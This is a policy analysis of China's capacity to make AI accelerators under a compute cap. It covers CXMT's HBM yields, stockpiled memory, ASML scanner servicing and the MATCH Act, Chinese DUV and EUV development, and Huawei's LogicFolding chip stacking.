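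The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* added that Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head were testing the memory and could use it in commercial products in 2027.

The best evidence on yield is Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters in October that 20–30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One of them expected limited production to begin within two months. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. The sources were anonymous, but their range includes the 25% that Wang and colleagues had estimated for HBM3. CXMT has sent customers a revised design meant to improve yield.

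Selling a product when up to 80% of it fails suggests that customers badly need it. Reuters reported in September that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20–50% as memory costs rose. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that Cambricon's sales then fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened.

*China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company had HBM in volume production by late November. Yet Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. This raises doubts about Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM in 2026. CXMT or XMC may be quietly supplying Huawei with a custom product. But if the memory is foreign, or if Huawei has shipped few of these accelerators, the estimate is too high.

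A delay in CXMT's expansion would also affect later years. If the whole expansion slipped by a year, the wafers available for 2028 would fall from 726,000 to about 385,000, and Huawei's output would fall by roughly half even if yields improved on schedule.

Other Chinese companies could make up some of the difference. In *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*, Tom's Hardware expects CXMT, XMC and XMC's affiliate YMTC to reach volume production of HBM3 in 2026 or 2027, but warns that stacking and packaging capacity could limit them. YMTC mainly makes flash memory, which is used for storage, but reportedly plans to use half of a new plant for DRAM. The packaging companies JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to stack CXMT's dies. Epoch AI expects two more DRAM makers, JHICC and Swaysure, to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030.

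### Stockpiled and illicit memory

Foreign memory has covered the shortage so far. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks that reached China, including 11.4 million from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million in the month between the announcement of the American controls in December 2024 and the compliance deadline. An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million were enough for about 1.6 million accelerators.

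Epoch AI expects this supply to run out in 2026. It assumes Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or 166 million gigabytes, and estimates that Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 122 million, including memory lost in failed packages. The remaining 45 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI thinks illicit imports in 2025 left Huawei with enough unused memory for another 150,000, which brings the number of 910Cs for 2026 to 430,000.

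Illicit imports during 2026 add only 80,000 accelerators to the estimate, though that number is speculative. To test the effect of illicit supply, Epoch AI supposes that in 2028 Huawei gets ten times as much illicit HBM as Chinese makers supply. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, but the memory would cost over $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible.

A much smaller flow of foreign HBM could undermine a strict cap. Huawei would need about 350 million gigabytes to raise its 2028 output from 1 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million. That is roughly 18 times Epoch AI's estimate of the illicit supply in 2025, so it would be hard to hide, but it is only about an eighth of what Nvidia would use in 2028 without a cap. A cap would also reduce Nvidia's demand for HBM, giving the Korean and American memory makers more reason to look for other buyers unless they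 switched to ordinary DRAM.

The 7 million stacks were shipped in one month. Governments would probably take much longer than that to negotiate a cap, and a state that expected to stay out could use the time to buy stacks.

### Accelerators without HBM

Huawei has also responded to the shortage with the Ascend 950PR, which uses slower memory. Epoch AI thinks this memory is similar to LPDDR, the DRAM used in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. A purported photograph of the 950PR supports this, since it shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The chip has 128 gigabytes of memory and can read 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 terabytes a second for the 950DT.

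Whether that difference matters depends on the task. When a user sends a prompt to a language model, the accelerator first processes the whole prompt in a stage called prefill. It handles many tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, so it uses each number it reads from memory in many calculations, and arithmetic speed is usually the limit. The accelerator then generates the answer one token at a time in a stage called decode. For each new token, it must read the model's weights again, along with stored data about the conversation.

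Suppose an accelerator holds 100 gigabytes of weights and reads all of them for each token. The 950PR could then generate at most 16 tokens a second for one user, and the 950DT 40. When a chip serves many users at once, one reading of the weights can serve all of them, but the chip must still read each conversation's stored data separately. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for prefill and saves its HBM for the 950DT.

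Slow memory may hurt the main stage of training less than it hurts decode, because the model is learning to predict existing text and processes many tokens together, as in prefill. Developers then commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and learns from the successful ones. This requires a lot of decode, which is partly why Patel and colleagues doubt that slower memory suits leading models. A government could still use 950PRs for the main stage and 950DTs for reinforcement learning, if the software and networking allowed it.

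Slower memory is too plentiful to serve as a chokepoint. If CXMT gets three times as many gigabytes from an ordinary DRAM wafer as from an HBM wafer, memory for 750,000 950PRs would take about 10,000 wafers a month, or 3% of its expected capacity at the end of 2026. At a 35% yield, 20,000 logic wafers a month could supply up to 4.8 million 950PRs, and their memory would take less than a fifth of that capacity. Those accelerators would count as 2.4 million H100-equivalents and use no HBM.

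Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's plans through 2029 that the company meant to repeat the 950PR's design. The name of the 960PR, due in 2027, suggests that Huawei may do so, but it doesn't confirm which memory the chip will use.

### A firmer lever than lithography, for a few years

Withholding HBM reduces output faster and by more than withholding EUV. Without EUV, SMIC can still make more logic dies than Huawei can use. Accelerators that use foreign HBM provide about 380,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026. If Huawei could no longer get foreign HBM, it would lose 43% of its output as soon as its stocks ran out, and slower memory could replace only part of the loss.

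If the cap is a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output, China's limited supply of high-bandwidth memory should be a strong constraint through 2027 and a useful one through 2028, but it will probably have stopped working by 2030. CXMT's recent delays could extend it by about a year. Forced conversion of DRAM lines, or many more accelerators like the 950PR, could end it sooner. The constraint lasts longer if the agreement measures memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic speed, because chipmakers then can't easily get around it by using slower memory. It does not prevent an individual training run from exceeding the MIRI draft's limit.

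Governments have already done most of what they can to limit China's HBM supply by banning sales of HBM to China. They can still enforce the ban and restrict the tools that CXMT and its partners need to make HBM. The current tool restrictions have gaps. The American company Lam Research can't freely sell China its machines for etching TSVs, but Epoch AI lists those of its Japanese rival Tokyo Electron as uncontrolled, along with most tools for dicing and bonding. Patel and colleagues, who favour tighter controls, think well-designed ones could greatly slow the conversion of DRAM lines to HBM. They also report that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, and that older bonding machines can do the job more slowly at little extra cost. New controls would therefore do most to limit the growth planned for 2028 and later, and they would need Japan's cooperation as much as America's.

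## Judging whether China can maintain and replace its DUV tools

SMIC prints its 7 nm-class chips on ASML's immersion scanners, a type of lithography machine. These scanners need constant upkeep, much of it from ASML's own engineers, and no Chinese company yet makes a proven substitute. Refusing to sell new scanners only slows a holdout's growth, but withdrawing support for existing ones could reduce its current output. The effect would depend on how long the scanners last without ASML's support and how soon Chinese ones can replace them.

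### The scanners already in China

China has 343 immersion scanners by the consultancy CTS's estimate, including 270 from ASML that can make 7 nm-class chips, according to Shilov (2026) in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. That total is more than two and a half times the roughly 130 immersion scanners ASML ships worldwide each year.

Many of these machines arrived recently. Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Gerke's *China hortet ASML-Technik* reports that the hoarded machines should be enough for several years of expansion. If so, a ban on new sales would have little effect on output until about the end of the decade.

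The number of wafers that one scanner can support follows from its speed:

$$\text{wafers a month} = \frac{\text{wafers an hour} \times \text{hours in a month} \times \text{availability}}{\text{immersion exposures per wafer}}$$

Availability here means the share of time a scanner spends exposing production wafers. A slow scanner might expose 100 wafers an hour and be available for 60% of a 720-hour month. If each finished wafer needs 35 immersion exposures, one such scanner supports about 1,200 finished wafers a month, and twenty support about 25,000.

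Better figures are available for two of these numbers. ASML's current flagship immersion scanner exposes 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. SemiWiki's estimate for TSMC's 5 nm process implies that making those chips without EUV would take at least 45 immersion exposures for the finest layers alone. SMIC's N+3 is less dense and may need fewer. The 60% availability is still an assumption.

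| Scanner speed | Exposures per wafer | Wafers a month from one scanner | Scanners needed for 60,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 wafers an hour | 35 | 1,200 | 49 |
| 100 wafers an hour | 45 | 960 | 63 |
| 330 wafers an hour | 35 | 4,100 | 15 |
| 330 wafers an hour | 45 | 3,200 | 19 |

Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Making that many would take fewer than a quarter of the 270 capable scanners, even with the slow machines. AnandTech estimated that a 5 nm process without EUV would need 110 masks. If every one of them needed an immersion scanner, which is very unlikely, the same output would take 153 slow machines.

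CXMT uses some of the remaining immersion scanners to make memory, and other fabs use them to make older kinds of logic chip. But China has several times as many capable scanners as its most advanced logic chips require, so if the government prioritized accelerators, it could lose much of the fleet before it had to make fewer of them.

### What ASML's servicing supplies

According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML keeps engineers at Chinese fabs full time. They carry out preventive maintenance, calibrate the machines and replace worn parts, including the excimer lasers, which produce the 193 nm light by sending electrical discharges through gas. The lasers come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from the Japanese company Gigaphoton.

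Calibration keeps overlay error down, because small changes in a scanner's lenses, stages or temperature shift the pattern it prints. ASML's software measures and corrects these shifts. Engineers can do some of this work remotely, so a servicing ban would have to cover remote work too.

Service spending gives a rough idea of how much support the machines need. According to IO+, ASML has $1–1.5 billion in service revenue at stake in China. If all of it came from the 343 immersion scanners, each would account for about $3–4 million a year. The true average is lower, because ASML also services older machines in China.

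### How fast output would fall without it

Nobody has published a measurement of how a fleet of immersion tools declines after its maker leaves. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect China's advanced lithography and etching tools to be inoperable within a year, but it doubts that fabs would stop so abruptly.

Most of the engineers who service China's DUV machines are Chinese, and many work for subcontractors, so fabs could hire them directly if ASML left. Replacement parts would be harder to get, though Beijing RSLaser might supply light sources, and unauthorised companies already sell parts for many chipmaking tools. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs have been preparing for a cut-off by using third-party engineers and grey-market parts to rebuild older ASML machines.

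The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are already barred from servicing tools in China's advanced fabs, yet SMIC has kept expanding. This shows that Chinese fabs can adapt to losing some support, but losing ASML's would probably do more damage. Tokyo Electron and other foreign suppliers could fill some of the gap the American companies left, but no other company could do that if ASML withdrew.

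Fabs could also take parts from one scanner to keep another running. Suppose half of the remaining machines failed every year and SMIC's advanced lines got priority for the ones still working. Starting from 270, the number of working machines would fall to 49 after about two and a half years, which is the number of slow machines needed for 60,000 wafers a month. It would fall to 17 after about four years, which is enough for the 20,000 wafers a month allotted to accelerators in the earlier calculations.

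That is an illustration rather than a forecast. Moving a scanner to another fab requires specialists who would be in short supply, and parts from one model may not fit another. CXMT would also need scanners to make HBM, which limits how many scanners memory fabs could give up. If a critical part failed on every machine at about the same age, taking parts from some machines to repair others wouldn't help for long.

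A servicing ban would therefore probably damage China's supply of ordinary memory and older chips well before it stopped accelerator production. That would hurt China and might persuade it to negotiate, but the ban would be a slow way to enforce a cap, especially if a holdout had spent a year or two stockpiling lasers and lenses.

### The MATCH Act

A bill before the US Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would block sales of immersion scanners to China and restrict the servicing of those already there. Its sponsors introduced it in both houses on 2 April 2026. The bill would treat every chipmaking facility of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT, YMTC, and their subsidiaries and affiliates as restricted (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026).

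The March draft, U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), works in this order:

1. American officials ask allied governments to adopt matching controls on equipment, components and servicing.
2. After 150 days, the officials must either certify that every allied supplier country has complied or list those that haven't. They may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
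3. If a country hasn't complied, the United States applies its own controls to that country's equipment. It claims this authority because the machines contain American technology or parts.

The draft counts repair, calibration, software updates, training and remote diagnosis as servicing. It requires a licence for any of these at a restricted facility and sets a policy of denying every application. It exempts existing fabs in China that foreign companies own and operate. This exemption would be a weakness under a cap, because a holdout government could seize the scanners and spare parts in those fabs.

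The draft would also restrict tools for making the through-silicon vias in HBM stacks, closing one of the gaps in the current controls on memory equipment. It covers Chinese toolmakers as well as chipmakers, so it could stop foreign companies from selling parts to a firm that builds Chinese scanners. All its provisions would expire after five years.

Congress has since narrowed the bill. *U.S. lawmakers scale back bill targeting Chinese chipmaking* reports that negotiators removed several broad equipment restrictions but kept the countrywide restriction on immersion scanners and the licence requirement for servicing. That article and ChinaTalk's account list only SMIC, CXMT and YMTC as restricted companies, while Faisal (2026), in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, still lists all five companies. The final text will determine whether Huawei's own fabs are covered by name, which matters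 because they could become China's second source of advanced wafers.

Negotiators also softened the rules on servicing. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools but would not be banned outright. The March draft already required licences, so the important change would be dropping the policy of denial. The administration could then let servicing continue for as long as it liked.

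The bill was not yet law on 5 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 36 to 8 in April, and in July senators put it into a package of amendments to the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) reports that it looked unlikely to pass until a scandal over smuggled Nvidia chips broke in November. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to attach it to the final defence bill. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) expects the final vote before the holiday recess.

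If the president signed it at the end of December, the 150 days would end in late May 2027, and a full extension would last until late August. Chinese fabs would have at least five months to buy spare parts. The March draft acknowledges the danger of stockpiling during an extension.

### The Dutch objections and the American replies

The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States deciding what a Dutch company may export. Its foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the MATCH Act with President Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December and has announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). If the bill passes, the Dutch government will formally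 ask Washington not to enforce it.

ASML also has a lot of money at stake. It expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and 葉 cites a JPMorgan estimate that the bill could cut its 2028 revenue by 10%. China could retaliate, perhaps by restricting raw materials. IO+ reports that China adopted decrees this year setting heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML might then have to break either American or Chinese law.

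The bill's supporters reply that the current arrangement is unfair and ineffective. American companies have lost Chinese business while Dutch and Japanese companies have kept theirs, and Ricketts' office says allied companies have replaced American tools with their own. Supporters also note that the bill puts diplomacy first. ChinaTalk adds that Washington has negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan over servicing for years without closing the gap between their restrictions and its own.

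Another objection is that the controls would strengthen the industry they are meant to hold back. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, says limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster. Critics cited by IO+ think a servicing freeze would encourage Chinese companies to take apart, modify and copy the scanners they have. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026) argues that Washington and the media have neglected the question of what happens to the installed machines once ASML has to abandon them.

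John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, answers that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out anyway. There is good evidence for the first claim. China already funds domestic scanners and, since the end of 2025, has required chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese companies. Beijing already wants its own industry, so a ban wouldn't create that ambition.

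Cutting Chinese fabs off from ASML could still speed up the development of Chinese scanners. A fab that can buy from ASML has little reason to put up with an unreliable Chinese scanner, but one without that choice would have to use it and help its maker fix the faults. *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) reports analysts' view that Chinese scanners don't threaten ASML's dominance unless the United States intervenes. Faster Chinese progress is probably an acceptable tradeoff for a cap meant to last two or three years, but it is a serious problem for one meant to last decades.

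The dispute also shows that a servicing ban would be a fragile part of a cap. Reiners writes that European governments don't share Washington's interest in undermining Chinese AI, and that the White House would have discretion over how strictly to apply the law. The Netherlands might be more willing to help enforce an AI agreement it had signed, but it is now fighting to keep ASML's engineers in Chinese fabs.

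### Who is building Chinese scanners

A Shanghai company has begun making immersion scanners, as The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported in July 2026. The company is Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The government founded Aishengna in 2023 with 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion. It has absorbed engineers from the startup Yuliangsheng and the older state-backed toolmaker SMEE.

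Aishengna aims to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The first ones should go to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT in 2026 for testing on production lines, not for volume output. Headlines that call this mass production overstate its scale. China imported 95 DUV systems in 2025, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026). ASML plans to raise its immersion capacity by 30% in 2027, to nearly 170 machines a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*. Aishengna's 2027 target is about an eighth of that capacity.

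Chinese scanners still use some critical parts from Japan, so export controls could restrict them as well as ASML's if Japan agreed. Delays at suppliers have already held back production this year, which makes the target of 20 look ambitious. But going from 5 machines to 20 means making only 15 more, and the government can direct money and engineers to the bottleneck.

SMIC has been testing a Yuliangsheng scanner since September 2025. The machine can print 28 nm-class chips with single exposures and 7 nm-class chips with multipatterning. The Financial Times compared it to an ASML model from 2008. According to van Gerven's *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool* (2025), even successful tests would leave years of work before high-yield mass production. SMIC reportedly planned to bring the tool into its production lines from 2027.

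SMEE's record is a reason to be cautious about announcements. In 2023 it announced an immersion scanner capable of making 28 nm chips, but no fab has deployed it. State media reported that the scanner had been successfully developed, then soon deleted the claim. The most advanced scanner SMEE sells doesn't use immersion and is designed for 90 nm-class chips.

SiCarrier, the toolmaker that Huawei created, is a shareholder in Yuliangsheng. It showed about 30 tools at a trade fair in March 2025, covering etching, deposition, measurement and testing. These matter because a fab needs all of them, and China is much further ahead in some than in lithography:

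| Type of tool | Chinese companies' share of Chinese fabs' purchases in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Etching and thin-film deposition | over 40% |
| Measurement and inspection | 25% |
| Lithography | 18% |
| All equipment | 35% |

The lithography figure overstates China's position, because most of those machines are for older chips and packaging. ASML has an estimated 98.7% of the world market for immersion scanners. China's strength in etching and deposition tools still helps, because self-aligned patterning shifts work to those tools, which China can increasingly replace, and away from scanners, which it can't. A holdout short of scanners would have a reason to use self-aligned patterning wherever the chip design allowed.

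### What twenty Chinese scanners could do

Twenty scanners are few by ASML's standards but could matter a great deal under a strict cap. At 100 wafers an hour, 60% availability and 45 exposures per wafer, they would support 19,000 wafers a month. That is close to the 20,000 Huawei would need to match Nvidia under a cap set at a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output, assuming a 35% die yield and enough memory.

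SMIC won't get all of the Chinese scanners, since Hua Hong and CXMT are also customers. With a third of them, SMIC could add about 6,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's advanced capacity to grow by 20,000 wafers a month in 2027, so its share of the scanners would cover less than a third of that year's expansion.

At 20 a year, Aishengna's scanners would take more than 13 years to match the 270 capable ASML scanners, even if they were equally fast. Replacing only the 49 slow machines needed for SMIC's advanced wafers would take about two and a half years. If half of the ASML fleet failed every year, the rest could still cover those wafers for about that long. A servicing ban might therefore never stop China's advanced production if Aishengna met its targets and its scanners worked as assumed, but the second condition is doubtful.

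### Why accuracy may matter more than numbers

Aishengna has not disclosed the speed or overlay error of its machine. ASML's best immersion scanners have an overlay error of 2.5 nm, and SMIC's N+3 process leaves little room for a larger error. The lines in its finest metal layer are about 23 nm wide, with gaps of about 10 nm between them. To cut one line without touching its neighbours, the fab has to print an opening that covers the line and ends in the gap on each side. If the opening ends in the middle of both gaps, it can shift by only about 5 nm before it leaves part of the line uncut or damages the next one.

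That 5 nm also has to cover rough edges and variations in line width. A scanner with an overlay of 2.5 nm uses half of it, and one with an overlay of 5 nm uses all of it. In December 2025 SMEE won a contract for a scanner with a specified overlay of 15 nm. That machine uses a longer wavelength and prints much coarser layers, so Aishengna's scanner should be far more accurate. Still, the contract suggests that Chinese lithography companies have to become much more accurate.

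Fabs could use the Chinese scanners for coarser layers and keep ASML's for the finest ones. This seems the most likely first use, since it would free some ASML capacity at less risk. Printing successive layers on different scanners would still add to the overlay error, because each scanner distorts patterns slightly differently. Fabs also need accurate measuring tools to detect that error, and most of those still come from abroad.

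Poor accuracy would quickly cancel the benefit of extra scanners. If a scanner's errors cut the yield of accelerator dies from 35% to 10%, 20 machines would produce about as many good dies as six machines at 35%. Poor reliability also reduces output. A scanner available 30% of the time instead of 60% processes half as many wafers. A fault that nobody notices for a day can ruin thousands of wafers.

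Aishengna has barely begun to learn from failures in its customers' fabs, which ASML has been doing for decades. Aishengna's first machines are therefore more valuable for what its engineers learn from them than for the wafers the machines expose.

### What would show real progress

Delivery of the first five scanners would be weak evidence that they work well, because the rule on domestic purchases gives Aishengna customers even if its machines are poor. Tom's Hardware suggests looking instead for production wafers that SMIC, Hua Hong or CXMT has validated on an Aishengna scanner, with published throughput and yield. Delivery of close to 20 machines in 2027 would show that the company had dealt with its supply problems, but not that the machines worked well.

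The yield figure should come with a list of the layers the Chinese scanner printed. A good result on a 28 nm chip, or on the coarse layers of a 7 nm chip, would be useful to China but would leave it dependent on ASML for the hardest steps. Repeat orders from a fab that could still buy ASML machines instead would also be convincing evidence. So would a switch from Japanese to Chinese parts without a loss of accuracy.

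Chinese companies may keep good results secret to avoid new controls, and a teardown of a finished chip can't easily identify which company's scanner printed it. A lack of published yields is therefore only modest evidence of failure. The most informative sign about maintenance would be a Chinese fab keeping its advanced ASML scanners at normal output for a year or more without ASML's parts, engineers or software.

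## Judging domestic EUV and chip stacking as later routes

SMIC can probably develop one or two more processes with DUV machines. To go further, China is developing its own EUV machine, and Huawei has begun stacking one layer of logic on another. EUV could eventually give SMIC much more computing power from each wafer, but probably not before the mid-2030s. Stacking will come sooner and make individual accelerators faster. However, stacking takes at least as much silicon for the same computing power, so it may not raise China's annual output.

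### The parts of an EUV machine

TrendForce (2025) lists four things that set EUV machines apart from DUV ones: the light source, the optics, the mask and the vacuum inside the machine. It estimates that each needs about ten years of research before it is nearly ready for volume production.

The tin plasma in ASML's light source reaches about 200,000 °C. The source has to keep its output steady from one pulse to the next and keep tin debris off the mirror that gathers the light.

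More mirrors then carry the light to the mask and on to the wafer. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of EUV light, so after eleven reflections, including the one off the mask, about 2% of the light reaches the wafer (0.70¹¹ ≈ 0.02). If the mirrors reflected 65%, less than 1% would reach it, and the machine would need a light source more than twice as strong to work at the same speed.

The stages that carry the mask and the wafer must move quickly in a vacuum and stop within nanometres of the right place. The mask is a mirror, and a flaw buried in its coating can print on every die. A fab also needs a light-sensitive film, called a resist, that suits EUV light.

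The mirrors are probably the hardest part of an EUV machine to copy. ASML gets some of them from a single supplier, the German company Zeiss. If one of these mirrors were as big as the Earth, its largest bump would be the size of a toy car, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. Chinese suppliers reportedly can't make mirrors this smooth yet. They may not even have mastered the easier optics for DUV, since China's flagship DUV scanner reportedly uses Zeiss lenses meant only for ASML (Stanciuc 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*).

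### The Shenzhen prototype

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built an EUV prototype. Jacobs writes in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* that engineers finished it in early 2025 and that it fills almost an entire factory floor. The prototype had generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

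The team includes former ASML engineers, some working under false names. About 100 young engineers take apart EUV and DUV components and try to reproduce them. Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes. One of the institutes, the Changchun Institute of Optics, integrated EUV light into a working optical system in early 2025, but its optics are still less accurate and consistent than Zeiss's.

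The prototype contains parts from older ASML machines and reportedly some export-restricted ones from Nikon and Canon, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025). Salvaged parts are enough for one prototype, but building dozens of machines would require a domestic supplier for each part.

There is little sign of faster progress since then. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that the prototype had yet to expose a wafer. In October, Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that Chinese EUV tools were in development, but WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) mentions no timetable. Chinese media had said in early 2025 that Huawei would start trial production that year and volume production in 2026, but no primary source confirmed this.

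### Chinese light sources

Several Chinese groups are working on the light source, using different methods:

| Developer | Method | Reported result | Level for commercial machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin Nan's team | Solid-state laser fired at tin | 3.42% conversion efficiency | About 5.5% |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | Electrical discharge assisted by a laser | About 100 W | About 600 W |
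| Langdao Silex | Laser-produced plasma | Over 15 W | About 600 W |
| Tsinghua University | Particle accelerator | Academic project | n/a |

Conversion efficiency is the share of the laser's energy that comes out as usable EUV light. At 5.5%, the laser has to supply 18 watts for every watt of EUV light. At 3.42%, it has to supply 29 watts, about 60% more. A developer could partly overcome this handicap with a more powerful laser.

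zhangxinyue (2025) reported the 3.42% figure in April 2025, more than a year before Tom's Hardware included it in its August 2026 survey. The figure comes from research that Lin, ASML's former head of light-source technology, led at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, and it doesn't show how much progress the team has made since then.

The Harbin figure of 100 W is also hard to interpret, because Tom's Hardware doesn't say whether it means power at the plasma or power delivered to the scanner's mirrors. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* describes China's discharge source as 20 times less powerful than ASML's and compares it to 15-year-old Western technology. Only one EUV scanner ever shipped with a discharge source, to the Belgian research institute imec in 2011. ASML chose the more complex laser-produced plasma instead because its higher output makes the machines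 far more profitable for customers.

The most recent announcement came from Langdao Silex, a startup founded in 2024 with roots at Tsinghua. In October 2026 it showed a prototype EUV light source made with 90% domestic components and said commercialisation would take three to five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. If exposure time depended only on power, the 15 W prototype would take 40 times as long as a 600 W source to expose each wafer. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names output power and long-term stability as the main obstacles.

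The Tsinghua accelerator would not need tin, because electrons circulating in a ring would produce the light. But the ring would be 100–150 metres around, and a scanner would still need the same hard-to-make mirrors.

Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China may be publicising prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies to relax their controls. He points out that a Korean company has also made an EUV source and printed a pattern with it, and that this achievement matters little for commercial chipmaking. The experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade.

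### How long ASML took

ASML had a working prototype in 2001 and began installing machines at research partners in 2006. Its customers introduced the first commercial EUV processes in 2018 and 2019. Applying the same intervals to the Shenzhen prototype gives these dates:

| Stage | ASML | China at ASML's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Working prototype | 2001 | 2025 |
| Machines for research | 2006 | 2030 |
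| Commercial chips | 2018–2019 | 2042–2043 |

The insiders' 2030 estimate is for working chips from a prototype, a milestone closer to ASML's research stage than to volume production. If China met that date and then completed the last stage in half the time ASML took, it would have commercial chips in about 2036.

China has good reasons to expect to develop EUV faster than ASML did. ASML spent years on EUV before anyone knew it would work commercially, and almost ran out of money. Chinese engineers know it works, have ASML parts to study, and can rely on state funding. SMIC would also be a guaranteed customer.

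But ASML could buy mirrors from Zeiss, while China has to develop its own along with the rest of the machine. Secrecy probably slows the work too, since engineers who can't tell colleagues their real names will find it harder to share what they know. TrendForce (2025) cites ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, as saying that the export ban would put China's chip industry 10 to 15 years behind. He has a commercial interest in how the ban is seen, but his estimate is consistent with commercial production in the second half of the 2030s.

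### How LogicFolding works

Huawei (2026) announced LogicFolding in May as a way to improve chips without finer printing, by splitting a circuit between two layers of silicon. In a process called hybrid bonding, the manufacturer aligns two finished wafers face to face, presses them together and heats them. The insulating surfaces bond, and copper pads on the two wafers expand until they fuse. A signal that would have crossed the die along a wire hundreds of micrometres long can then pass directly to the other layer.

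This works only if the connections are very dense. He Tingbo (2026), in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*, says the pads in Huawei's first folded chip are 1.5 micrometres apart, compared with about 10 in some of the most advanced stacked logic chips on the market. That spacing gives the chip 50 million vertical connections, of which 10–15% carry signals. She runs Huawei's semiconductor business, so her measurements are detailed, but she has a stake in the chip's success.

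The first folded chip is the Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone processor that Huawei's papers call the Kirin 2026. Huawei claims that, at the same performance as the previous Kirin, the chip uses 66% less power in the part that runs AI models (the NPU), 58% less in the graphics processor and 41% less in the fast processor cores (Li 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*). Huawei also reports a 13% higher peak clock speed, but Epoch AI points out that the fast cores can't have both gains at once, because the power saving comes from running them more slowly and at a lower voltage.

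### Why higher density doesn't mean more computing power per wafer

Huawei says that density rose from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. The starting figure is higher than the 113 million that Ahmad and Wagner calculated for N+3 because the two use different formulas. He Tingbo (2026), in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*, calculates density as two transistors divided by the gate pitch times the cell height. For N+3, which has a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 228 nm, this gives 154 million.

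The new figure counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. If both layers cover the whole footprint, each has 119 million transistors per square millimetre, 23% fewer than the flat chip. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* reports the same objection from SemiAnalysis, which calculates that an AMD accelerator with two layers would reach 460 million per square millimetre by Huawei's method.

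The NPU's power fell by 66% and its power per unit of footprint by 73%, which implies that its footprint grew by about a quarter. With two layers, the new NPU could contain 2.5 times as much silicon as the old one. At full speed, it does 2.4 times as much work, so its performance per unit of silicon would have hardly changed.

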